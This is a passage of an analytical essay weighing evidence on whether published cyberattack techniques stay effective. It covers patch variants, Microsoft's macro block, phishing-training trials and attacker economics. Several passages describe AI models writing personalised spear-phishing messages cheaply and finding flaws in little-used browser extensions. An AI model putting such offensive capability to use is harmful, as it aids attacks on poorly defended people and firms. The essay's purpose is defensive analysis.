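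Ukraine had several known alternatives. Its forces used drones to destroy jammers before firing guided rockets, and its military command asked for M26 rockets, which scatter small explosives over a wide area and have no guidance to jam. British Storm Shadow missiles carry two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Michael Bohnert, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, told the New York Times that even changing the time and place of launch can help, according to Online.UA. Ukrainian officials expect the weapons that work now to become less effective within a year as well.

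The speed of the change depended on who could make it. Patt says that Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% "efficiency", a measure he does not define, while units that waited for companies to make changes struggled to reach 20%.

Replacements for the Excalibur itself took much longer. The U.S. Army has worked to upgrade the shell for places where GPS is unreliable, and has added protection against jamming to one version of a similar guidance kit. The manufacturers are also developing a version with a sensor that finds the target directly. *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test* (Molinelli, 2025) reports that this version passed an important test in 2025. The hit rate had fallen to 6% about two years earlier. Engineers already knew that a shell can find its target without GPS, and the time went into building one that survives being fired from a gun.

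## Does a defence against a known technique also stop its variants?

A GPS jammer interferes with every shell that relies on GPS, including designs nobody has built yet. Few computer defences are that general. Some recognise only a single malicious file, while others remove a whole kind of weakness. Premise 3, that defences also stop close variants of a published attack, may therefore hold only at some levels of attack knowledge.

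### What an attacker has to change

In 2013, the security researcher David Bianco ranked the clues that give an attack away by how hard they are for the attacker to change, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. In Cisco's description, the base consists of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Almost any change to the file produces a different hash. Internet addresses are next, followed in order by domain names, the traces an attack leaves on networks and machines, and the attacker's tools. Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top. An attacker can easily switch to a new address, but Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* describes techniques as "sticky and expensive" to change.

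The ranking is based on practitioners' experience, not on measurements of the effort involved, and AI may already have made part of it outdated. Tools rank just below the top because writing a new one used to take skilled work, but the Russian operation GTG-20006 rebuilt its tools with AI's help. TrustedSec notes that models can also reword fraudulent emails to get past filters that match text. If changes like these keep getting easier, what defenders learn from one attack will be less useful against later ones when they can recognise only particular files, tools or messages.

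Defenders can try to detect the technique instead. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for this, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released in 2023. But attackers can usually carry out one technique in many ways, and a rule that recognises only one of them may still count as covering the technique. The Center studied 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and concluded that the technique labels on the rules do not show how deep or good the coverage is. Its case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in which versions of each technique the rules catch. An organisation may therefore believe it is protected against a technique when it has only prepared for the best-known version.

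### Patches that leave a way back in

Attackers sometimes get around a patch by using a variant of the original flaw, although a patch should be more dependable than a detection rule because it removes the flaw itself. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Maddie Stone (2021) of Project Zero, Google's zero-day research team, found that a quarter of the zero-days detected that year (6 of 24, according to WeLiveSecurity, 2021) were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone said that attackers had revived some of the exploits by changing only a line or two of code. One flaw in Internet Explorer was a variant of three earlier ones, all of which attackers had already used.

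The share of variants was higher in 2022. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 among the 18 zero-days disclosed by mid-June, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) put the full-year figure at 17 of 41. Patches may have become less thorough, attackers may have used more variants, or defenders may have become better at recognising them. Google thinks the increase probably has a combination of these causes. The counts are small and several years old.

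Google calls a patch complete when it fully fixes a flaw everywhere the flaw occurs. Software makers often block only the path used in the sample attack they received, which leaves other paths to the same flaw open. Later changes to the software also undo some fixes. A flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, was fixed in 2013, reintroduced in 2016, and in use by attackers in 2022.

Defences for the graphics driver of many Android phones were both incomplete and slow to arrive. The first patch, for a flaw that attackers had used in 2021, did not stop a variant of it. The chip designer ARM released a second patch in January 2022, when the variant was already known to be under attack, but phone makers had to pass the patch on to their customers. Eleven months later, attackers could still use the same exploit against Samsung's current browser, and the fix did not appear in Android's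 security bulletin until June 2023.

However, the 17 of 41 counts only attacks that got through, so it doesn't measure how often patches fail. A better estimate starts with the 69 zero-days that Google counted in 2021. Seven of them, about one in ten, had a variant that attackers were caught using in 2022. That is a minimum, because some attacks go unnoticed and others may come later. Still, it suggests that most patches for zero-days stop close variants for about a year, while the minority that fail account for a large share of the next year's attacks. Premise 3 therefore has more support here than the 17 of 41 suggests.

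### Techniques that stay in use

Techniques seem to last much longer than the particular flaws they exploit. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results* covers 1.6 million sightings of attack techniques collected from August 2021 to September 2023, mostly from security companies' automated alerts. Contributors saw 173 of the 201 main techniques in the ATT&CK database, but the 15 most common made up 82% of all sightings. In the previous edition, the top 15 made up 90%.

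The list was only moderately stable. Seven of the previous top 15 techniques dropped out, including the top-ranked one, scheduling a task to run automatically. The use of command and scripting tools moved up from second place to first.

These movements are hard to interpret because, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns, they may show what defenders have learned to detect rather than what attackers do. The Center's *Additional Analysis* acknowledges that nearly 80% of the data had not been checked by a person. Changes to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, hardly appeared before 2023 and then became the most reported technique that year, but a new detection setting at one or more contributors could explain the rise.

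Other sources agree that a few techniques dominate, but not on which ones:

| Source | What it examined | Most common technique |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Threat-Informed Defense | 1.6 million sightings, 2021–23 | Command and scripting tools |
| Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* | 22 industry sources | Use of valid accounts |
| eSecurity Planet's *Picus Red Report 2026 Shows Attackers Favor Stealth Over Disruption* | 1.1 million malicious files, 2025 | Hiding code inside a legitimate program |

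The use of valid accounts is not in the Center's top 15. A program that scans files detects little of an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, so each ranking depends heavily on where its compilers looked. The evidence that techniques persist is better within a single source. Hiding code inside a legitimate program was the most common technique in data from the security company Picus for the third year running, and it appeared in 30% of the malware samples. Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) also describes a group of techniques as prevalent "year-after-year".

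These techniques probably last partly because they use functions the network's owner needs. Administrators run their networks with command and scripting tools, so they cannot remove those tools the way they would patch a flaw. They have to tell hostile use from normal use, and attackers can adjust their behaviour to look normal. But these counts measure how often defenders notice a technique and are weak evidence of how often it succeeds, so a technique can stay common in them while a growing share of attempts fail.

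Defences can reduce a technique's value without removing the function it uses, as with PowerShell, the scripting system built into Windows. Security researchers published PowerView, a tool that shows how an intruder can find privileged users and move through a company's Windows network. In *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (Frank, 2026), a co-founder of the security company SpecterOps recalls that defenders could then reproduce the techniques, test their controls and build detections. Windows also gained a way to log the script code that runs and an interface that lets security products inspect it. Both work on the script itself, so they should catch more variants than a list of known files would.

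This is one of the better cases for the argument from publicity, because defenders learned directly from the published work. But the causal claim is weaker than it first appears, because Frank credits publication with the detections and ties the improved logging only to general progress in PowerShell security. His company also grew out of this research community and has an interest in open publication being seen as valuable.

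PowerView later led to BloodHound, a program that maps the chains of permissions connecting an ordinary account to an important one. Removing a permission from such a chain blocks every tool that would have used it, including tools not yet written. But each defender has to make the change on their own network, so this protection spreads no faster than repairs for published flaws, many of which have stayed open.

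Backups offer similar protection against ransomware, which attackers use to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for their return. An organisation with backups can restore its files whether or not it recognised the program that encrypted them. Picus attributes a 38% fall in ransomware encryption to better backups, according to Cyber Magazine's *Picus Red Report 2026 Finds 38% Drop in Ransomware Attacks*. Picus also thinks that attackers turned to stealing data, which backups don't prevent. The figures and the explanation come from one company, but the reported shift fits a common pattern in which a defence stops variants of one technique and attackers switch to another.

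### Old weaknesses and structural defences

Classes of weakness last longest. Memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program misuse its working memory, accounted for the vast majority of the zero-days detected in 2020, according to Stone. Injection, in which a program treats an attacker's data as instructions, has been just as hard to eliminate. The WordPress flaw that a researcher recently found with an AI model's help began with an injection into a database query. The flaw was in the core of WordPress, which has about half a billion installations and had been examined for more than 20 years. Documenting a class of weakness evidently does not eliminate it, because programmers keep writing new code and can repeat old mistakes in it.

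Defenders have made some classes of flaw much harder to exploit. Modern systems place a program's parts at unpredictable locations in memory, refuse to run data as code and restrict the order in which a program's instructions can execute. A program may still have a memory flaw, but an attacker has to get past these protections to exploit it. TrustedSec thinks these protections have made entire kinds of exploit harder, less reliable and more expensive.

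TrustedSec's other example is the exploit kit, a package of attacks that criminals used against people's browsers. These kits flourished because many people ran browsers with vulnerable plugins (add-on programs) and rarely updated them. Browser makers abandoned that plugin design and put web pages in sandboxes, which limit what an attacker can reach after breaking in. The kits became harmless because of these software changes, which affected new exploits as well as old ones, and not because people had read about the individual exploits.

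TrustedSec gives no figures for this, and the available counts settle little. Google found that zero-days aimed at browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022. It attributes the fall partly to new browser defences and partly to attackers moving towards exploits that need no click from the victim and usually target other parts of the device. But the total number of zero-days also fell, from 69 to 41, so the browsers' share barely changed, from 38% to 37%. If attackers had simply moved to other targets, that share should have fallen, unless defenders missed many of the attacks on other software. That is possible, since Google considers no-click attacks especially hard to detect. The fall in browser zero-days is compatible with stronger browser defences but is poor evidence for them.

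The continued dominance of memory corruption among zero-days does not show that the protections failed, because zero-days include only attacks that overcame the defences of their time. Many are the work of skilled and well-funded groups. Memory corruption could remain these groups' main method while becoming too difficult for most criminals. Old instructions would then lose value, though less for an attacker who can adapt them than for one who relies on them as written.

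### What happened when Microsoft blocked macros

Microsoft's campaign against malicious macros shows how well a general defence can work and how attackers respond. A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Criminals used to email documents with hostile macros and persuade recipients to turn them on. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that it would block the two main types by default. Office blocks the more common type when the document carries a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet.

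The use of macros in email attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, according to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022). Proofpoint, which sells email security, counted attack campaigns that its researchers had analysed by hand. A single group could change these counts a lot, and macro use rose in March 2022 largely because one criminal group sent more messages. But the decline lasted, and in early 2023 macros "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data, according to its *Crime Finds a Way* (2023). IBM X-Force, using its own data, found that spam carrying documents with the more common type of macro fell by 93% over a year.

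Much of the early decline came before the block was fully in force. Microsoft completed the change in July 2022, according to CyberScoop (2023), and The Record reported that the company briefly reversed it that month after customers complained. Many attackers apparently switched because they had heard the block was coming. Publicity about a defence can therefore reduce the use of a technique before the defence itself has stopped many attacks.

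Attackers already had an alternative in container files, which hold other files inside them. Some of these carried the internet label themselves but didn't pass it on to their contents. MITRE's ATT&CK entry for this workaround, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, cites descriptions from 2020, before Microsoft had announced either block. While macro use was falling, the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using one type of container had started using it after January 2022.

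These percentages are not enough to establish that attackers fully replaced the macro campaigns they lost. A 175% increase in campaigns using the alternatives offsets a 66% fall in macro campaigns only if there were initially at least about 38% as many of them as macro campaigns. If there were 10% as many, the increase replaced only about a quarter of the lost campaigns.

Microsoft then closed the workaround for one popular type of container in November 2022, and its use declined too. Attackers turned to malicious advertisements and manipulated search results, and in January 2023 they began using files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, according to CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments*. Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* (2023) describes another substitute, HTML smuggling, which hides a malicious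 file inside a web page or attachment.

This constant switching made the criminals' work harder. Before the block, those who broke in by email could use the same predictable sequence of steps for long periods. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reports that afterwards no single method worked reliably for everyone. The more capable groups had the time and money to experiment, and others copied a successful method within weeks or months. By 2026, Red Canary was reporting "paste-and-run" campaigns, which trick people into running a harmful command themselves. The block had nearly eliminated the macro technique, but attackers could still get in by persuading someone to run something harmful.

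### The value of knowing many techniques

The macro case also explains why broad coverage can keep its value while individual techniques lose theirs. Suppose an organisation's defences have cut the chance that any one documented technique works to 10%. An attacker who knows one technique succeeds one time in ten. If an attacker knows 20 and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

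1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The assumption of independence matters a great deal because one control can block many techniques. Application control, which lets only approved programs run, can stop the same malicious program whether it arrives through a macro, a container file or a OneNote page. If it blocks all 20 techniques, an attacker who knows all of them is no better off than one who knows a single technique. Knowing many techniques is therefore most useful against organisations that have answered each published attack with its own narrow defence. TrustedSec recommends controls like application control partly because they still work when the attacker knows exactly how the defender's detection software makes its decisions.

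## Do people learn to resist tricks they have been warned about?

After Microsoft blocked macros, criminals could still persuade people to run something harmful. Software updates can't make people harder to persuade, so employers train their staff. Phishing means sending messages made to look as if they come from a trustworthy sender, usually to obtain a password or get a harmful program running. It is one of the best-documented attacks, and many employees take a course on it every year. If warnings make a trick less effective, trained people should fall for it less often.

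### The San Diego trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake message a month. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, a click led to a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or about the message the employee had just fallen for.

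Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. This difference is statistically significant but far smaller than the differences between messages. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%.

A rough calculation shows what this means for an attacker who wants a 90% chance that at least one recipient clicks. If each recipient clicks with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p) messages:

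| Case | Share who click | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average message, untrained staff | about 14% | 16 |
| Average message, trained staff | about 12.3% | 18 |
| Outlook password message | 1.8% | 127 |
| Vacation policy message | 30.8% | 7 |

Training means this attacker has to send two more emails, while choosing a better subject reduces the number by 120. Not every click leads to a break-in, so a real attacker would need to send more emails than each row shows.

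Training helped most against a fake warning about the recipient's login account, which fooled 3.4% of the control group but only about 1.1% of the trained groups. This is thin evidence that very familiar tricks become less effective, because training made no clear difference to the password message, which was just as familiar. Trained and untrained staff did equally badly on the vacation message.

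The lessons had little chance to work, because more than half ended within ten seconds and employees completed only 24%. Those who had finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later, though people who choose to finish a lesson may be more careful anyway. The hospital's separate annual course was compulsory but did no better. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

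### When lessons backfire

An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), tested more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and found that lessons of this kind did not make people more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But Ho and colleagues report that employees in the follow-up who received lessons did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences for failing again, and they infer that the main benefit comes from the reminder. The follow-up also found that training could make employees overconfident.

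In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied how clicking on a simulated phishing email affects a person's later behaviour, using data on 19,341 staff at an American university across 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Those who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Much of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, they estimate that a click and the lesson that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

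This effect was stronger when the next message used similar persuasive cues. If people learned to recognise a trick from its description, they should have done best against messages similar to the one they had just fallen for. Hydari and colleagues suspect that people become bolder when a mistake has no consequences. Lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed the effect, so the problem may lie partly in the teaching. However, the university gave a lesson to everyone who clicked, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click.

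### Studies that find larger effects

Other studies report much bigger improvements. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (*Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, 2025) sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing messages to about 1,300 employees of a European holding company during 2024. Anyone who failed had to complete a short lesson before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

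Mandatory lessons may well work better than ones people can close after a few seconds. But the study had no untrained group, and failure rates for its messages ranged from 0% to 36%, as widely as in San Diego, so a change in the mix of messages alone could produce a large fall. The lowest overall rate, 2.8%, came in August, when much of the staff was on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also report that employees who failed and took the lesson were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake, but their own figures do not support this. Of all employees, 35.5% failed at least once and 23% failed exactly once, so about 35% of those who failed did so again. Employees who had failed once were therefore about as likely to fail again as employees overall were to fail at all, even though they had fewer months left in which to do it.

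KnowBe4, which sells security training, claims a still larger effect. Its data show that the share of employees in African organisations likely to fall for phishing drops from 35.9% to 7.4% after a year of training, according to IT-Online's *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (2026). This too appears to be a before-and-after comparison without an untrained group. KnowBe4 also supplied the material for the annual course in San Diego. Click rates can fall because employees learn to recognise the exercises, as Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) points out, and that does not prepare them for an unfamiliar attack.

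The randomised trials deserve more weight because they compare trained and untrained people who received the same messages. They suggest that training as most employers now run it has only a small effect, but they don't show whether longer, compulsory and better-designed lessons could do more.

### Why warnings do not build up

People can know a trick well and still fall for it. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) did a meta-analysis of 69 studies of security training. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by about 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. The estimated improvement in behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero.

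Inattention explains part of the gap. People in a lesson are checking whether a message is fake, but at work they are trying to get through their email. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which multitasking and a heavy memory load severely impaired detection. Employees may not notice how much this affects them. When the security company Darktrace surveyed 1,000 American office workers, 80% were confident they could spot phishing, but only 32% spotted a realistic example, according to TechRadar's *US workers think they're pretty good at spotting phishing emails*.

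What people do learn also fades. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes rose after training but returned to their old level within four or five months, and another in which the gain disappeared after one month. If so, an annual warning would leave people unprotected for most of the year.

Staff turnover removes some of the remaining resistance. During the holding company's hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of staff but about 25% of failures, so they failed at least three times as often as their colleagues. This is some evidence that experience helps, although new employees are also less familiar with the company's genuine emails.

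A general warning that someone will try to deceive you seems to offer limited protection. The San Diego employees knew that the hospital ran simulated attacks, though not when, and 56% of them still clicked at least once in eight months. A warning closer to the event might work better. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues gave some staff at a Norwegian hospital a message meant to make them notice the conflict between knowing the risks and clicking anyway. In a simulated attack soon afterwards, 14 of the 32 who saw the message clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who did not see it (65%). The groups were so small that a rough 95% interval for the message's effect runs from a 3-point increase in the click rate to a 44-point decrease, and real attacks don't come with a reminder just before them.

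The European study offers one hint that some well-known tricks have become less effective. Messages that invoked urgency or authority, the classic warning signs, worked no better than others, while appeals to helpfulness and messages that seemed to come from inside the company worked slightly better. Tóth and colleagues think people may have grown used to the older appeals, in which case attackers could switch to different ones. But all of these correlations were below 0.1, and the study has no earlier measurement to show that urgency once worked better on the same staff.

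### Phishing written by AI

Experiments that compare AI with human writers have mostly found little difference. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. Messages by human experts and fully automated messages each persuaded 54% to click, and AI messages with human help persuaded 56%, compared with 12% in the control group. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and experts could differ by 20 points or more in either direction. The gap between any of them and the control group is much harder to explain by chance.

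*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) describes an 11-month test at a university with about 9,000 employees, using messages that seemed to come from inside the organisation. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), the AI-written messages were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

A newer experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of adding personal detail to phishing messages. Its system started with only the email addresses of about 7,700 people, searched for each address, and wrote a message based on what it found, such as the person's job and interests. The recipients worked at a German technical university, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). Phishing Tackle, a company that sells phishing training,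 reports that the personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

In phishing messages, personal detail probably matters more than fluent writing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had AI models rate machine-written messages alongside real phishing emails from a reporting service. The raters found personalisation in 75–92% of the AI's messages but in 8.6% of the real emails they classed as spear phishing. The study attributes the AI's advantage mainly to information from social media, not just to fluent writing. However, the AI ratings do not measure how many people would click.

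AI seems to have revived a well-known trick, spear phishing, rather than invented a new one. Spear phishing used to take so much work that attackers mostly reserved it for people such as finance directors and system administrators, as Phishing Tackle notes. Ordinary employees got generic phishing emails and learned to spot those. A generic email with better wording is only a variant, but it gets past people who look for spelling mistakes and clumsy language. A model needs broad coverage and some facts about the target to write these messages, but hardly any originality.

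### Defences that do not rely on judgement

An organisation can adapt even if its employees do not. Filters stop most malicious email before anyone sees it. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them, but even a 99.9% success rate could let through some 15,000 malicious ones.

Employees can also protect one another by reporting suspicious messages. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports let a large company detect new campaigns quickly with a manageable amount of work. Across 13.9 million simulated messages, about one recipient in ten made a report, according to Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026). If 50 people receive the same message and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^50, or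 about 99.5%, compared with 10% for a message sent to one person. Easy personalisation could therefore weaken this defence too, because a report of one message is less help in finding the others if each is different.

With phishing-resistant login, employees don't have to judge whether a login page is real. A physical security key, or a passkey stored on a phone or computer, holds a separate secret for each website and uses it only at that site's real address. A fake login page has a different address, so it gets nothing usable, however convincing it looks. This stops attacks that collect passwords on copied pages, including future versions of them.

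Ordinary one-time codes lack this property, because people can type them into the wrong page. Criminals can now cheaply buy kits that defeat such logins, according to Help Net Security. The trade in these kits suggests that many accounts still depend on codes or on passwords alone, since the kits would be little use if security keys were standard. Even with keys, one click can install a harmful program without any login, and in some newer schemes the victim approves the attacker's access on the genuine site. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the personalised-phishing experiment, therefore advises organisations to assume that attackers will get into some accounts and to limit what they can do from there.

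Payment checks work similarly. The German article *Warum Anti-Phishing-Seminare fast nie etwas bringen* recommends that two people approve each payment and that staff confirm any change of bank details through a separate channel. Staff still have to follow these rules when a message tells them to hurry, but they don't have to judge whether the message is genuine.

These protections are weakest where no organisation runs them. In the simulations that Help Net Security describes, small and medium-sized businesses clicked more, gave away more passwords and reported less than larger firms. Private individuals can use passkeys on sites that offer them, but they usually have no security team to alert and no colleague who must approve a transfer. A security key can't stop a fraudster who persuades someone to send money from their own account, because the login is genuine. Unless the bank intervenes,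 the only defence left is the victim's judgement, which training has barely improved even among hospital staff who practised every month.

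## Why do attackers keep using old techniques?

As long as people keep clicking on familiar phishing messages, criminals have little reason to write new ones. Similarly, attackers have little reason to look for new software flaws while known ones still work. Even a technique that fails nine times in ten can be an attacker's best choice if a replacement is expensive. How much a technique's falling success rate matters therefore depends on attackers' costs. Those costs also influence whom they attack, which bears on premise 4, that the attacks that matter are those on adaptive targets.

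### The work-averse attacker

In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) assume that attackers avoid work, whereas security advice is often based on the idea that they will eventually use any flaw they can. The model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of similar machines and don't mind which ones they get. Such an attacker has to do a lot of work up front for each new exploit but very little to keep an old one going, since software can disguise an old attack from antivirus products within minutes.

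Suppose the attacker starts with one exploit and adds a second at time T. Revenue at a later time t is then

revenue = r × N × [θ × e^(−λt) + (θ′ − θ) × e^(−λ(t − T))]

Here N is the number of target machines, r is the revenue from each one, and λ is the rate at which owners patch. The old exploit initially works on a share θ of the machines, and the two exploits together work on a share θ′. The first term shrinks from the start as owners patch. The second term includes only machines that the old exploit never worked on.

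If two flaws are in the same version of the same program, they affect the same machines, so exploiting the second gains the attacker nothing. Mass attackers should therefore use only one exploit per software version. They should also wait longer to replace it when a new exploit is expensive, and switch sooner when a new one opens up many more machines or when each machine earns them more.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, collected in July 2013 and covering up to three years. They could not observe when attackers adopted an exploit, so they took pairs of attacks on similar computers and checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. In every type of software, pairs that used the same flaw were the most common. A new flaw became more likely than the old one only when the attacks were about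 800 days apart, and about 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, put an exploit's life at two years. It also found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on how long a flaw had been known. Attackers seem to have switched when their old exploit had no machines left to attack, regardless of what else had been published in the meantime.

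In one exception that is especially relevant to AI, attackers used two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7, although the model predicts that one would have been enough. The published code for one exploit was a rearrangement of the code for the other, with different variable names, so the second had taken almost no effort to make. In the model, as the effort needed to make a new exploit approaches zero, attackers stop being selective and might use any flaw.

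These data are old, and security software records only the attacks it recognises, which probably makes old exploits look more dominant than they were. The regressions explain only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not be avoiding work. Perhaps very few people could write reliable exploits, or attackers had trouble finding suppliers for the other parts of an attack. But a shortage of skilled labour would matter here in much the same way as a dislike of work, because AI could make up for the shortage or reduce the work.

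### A few flaws carry most attacks

The model fits a pattern that many studies have found. According to Allodi and Etalle (2017), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, exploit kits drove millions of attacks with only three or four exploits each. Even zero-days were very unequal. In one worldwide record of fewer than twenty, two accounted for two million attacks and the rest for a negligible number. Slow patching would explain why attackers prefer some flaws, but Allodi and Etalle argue that it can't explain why the others fall several orders of magnitude behind. (Their figure of 600 days before attackers replace an exploit comes from the work-averse research, so it is not independent confirmation.)

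Allodi and Etalle distinguish ready-made attacks, which criminals can buy or download, from attacks tailored to one victim. Sellers update a ready-made attack when it stops working well against targets as a whole. A company that repairs its own systems protects itself but gives the seller almost no reason to update the attack. Attackers who tailor an attack do adapt to the individual victim, but this takes much more work. An intruder might enter a power company's office network with ready-made tools, then need months to find a way to the machinery. Allodi and Etalle expect attackers with few resources to stop after the first stage.

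Criminal markets show these costs more directly. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) examines a prominent Russian forum that Allodi spent about six months getting into. Sellers there offered 89 exploits for 57 flaws between 2010 and 2017, at roughly $150 to $8,000 each. The median gap between new exploits for the same maker's software was 175 days, but a quarter of the gaps were at most 62 days and another quarter were more than 401. However, the delay between a flaw's disclosure and the appearance of an exploit shrank by about 30% each year.

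The prices also suggest that age alone did little to reduce the value of exploits for some very widely used software. In Allodi's regression on 39 separately sold exploits, doubling the time a flaw had been public lowered the estimated price by about 60% for Java exploits, but by only about 5% for Microsoft exploits and practically nothing for Adobe exploits. These estimates are rough because only five of the exploits were for Java and the data are asking prices.

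This partly supports the claim that a model's knowledge of many documented flaws adds less danger than it seems to, though the reason is unrelated to defenders. Mass attackers already had far more documented flaws than they wanted, so a model that can recite thousands more would have added little to what they could earn. This holds only as long as turning a documented flaw into a working attack takes a lot of work.

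### What stays out of the public record

The public record is also a selective sample of what attackers know. *Attributing Hacks* describes hackers who keep an exploit to themselves until vulnerable sites run short, but it mentions this only as background and doesn't measure it. A small piece of direct evidence comes from the Russian forum, whose administrators blocked a $3,000 sale because the exploit was already public or soon would be. All the flaws in Allodi's sample had public entries, so the sellers were charging for working code that buyers couldn't get for free.

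Professional testers may also start sharing less. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's attack-simulation work, expects serious discussion to move to invite-only groups, where AI developers cannot collect it, while the basics stay public. He already sees conference speakers describing techniques without releasing the full code, and toolmakers giving new programs only to people they know. He argues that people once needed skill and practice to turn a published technique into an attack, which gave defenders time, and that AI is shortening this delay.

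If he is right, public data will become more outdated. A model trained on it would cover the basics and the methods attackers have already used up, but less of what currently works best. This supports the argument from publicity, though outdated data would hinder mass attackers little if they can use the same exploit for two years.

Secrecy also makes defenders' work harder. Fussell expects that security companies that build detections from public research will need more private partnerships, and that unpublished methods will stay effective for longer. An attacker who obtained one of those methods could still use a model for the documented parts of the attack. Fussell gives no figures for how much sharing has moved, and IBM sells testing that would become more valuable if fewer people knew the best methods.

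### Organisations that attackers had no time for

The main objection to premise 4 is that many organisations have escaped attack without being well defended. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", firms that run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. They seem to be common. In a UK government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor login.

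According to Murphy and Stone, a shortage of attackers protected these firms. Skilled people had to choose the target, find a way in and move through an unfamiliar network, and many people with those skills could earn a good living legally. The risk of arrest discouraged others. A firm could reasonably conclude that nobody would bother to attack it and spend its money elsewhere.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity". Its example is a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of expert intrusion because experts have more valuable targets. Irregular sells security testing for AI models, so it benefits when customers worry about this. But the explanation does not depend on Irregular's test results, and it fits the concentration that Allodi and Etalle describe.

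Scarcity protects obscure software too. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the value of an attack as

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Criminals therefore concentrated on popular programs, and honest researchers also had little reason to examine obscure ones. Many obscure programs may contain simple flaws that nobody has looked for.

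Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long since surpassed by newer models, reported flaws in 54 of them. People checked the reports by hand and confirmed 19, three of them highly severe. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the time spent checking. Carlini and colleagues judged this still too expensive for criminals, given how few users each extension had, but expected the price to fall.

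They also reported the flaws to the extensions' developers. Only one developer replied and fixed the problem. Users of the other extensions could uninstall them but couldn't repair them, and most would never have heard of the flaws. All of these extensions had been vulnerable even though the attack techniques were well known.

### When does a small target become worth attacking?

A simple calculation shows how the cost of an attempt changes the picture. An attack on one more target pays if

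p × g > c + C / n

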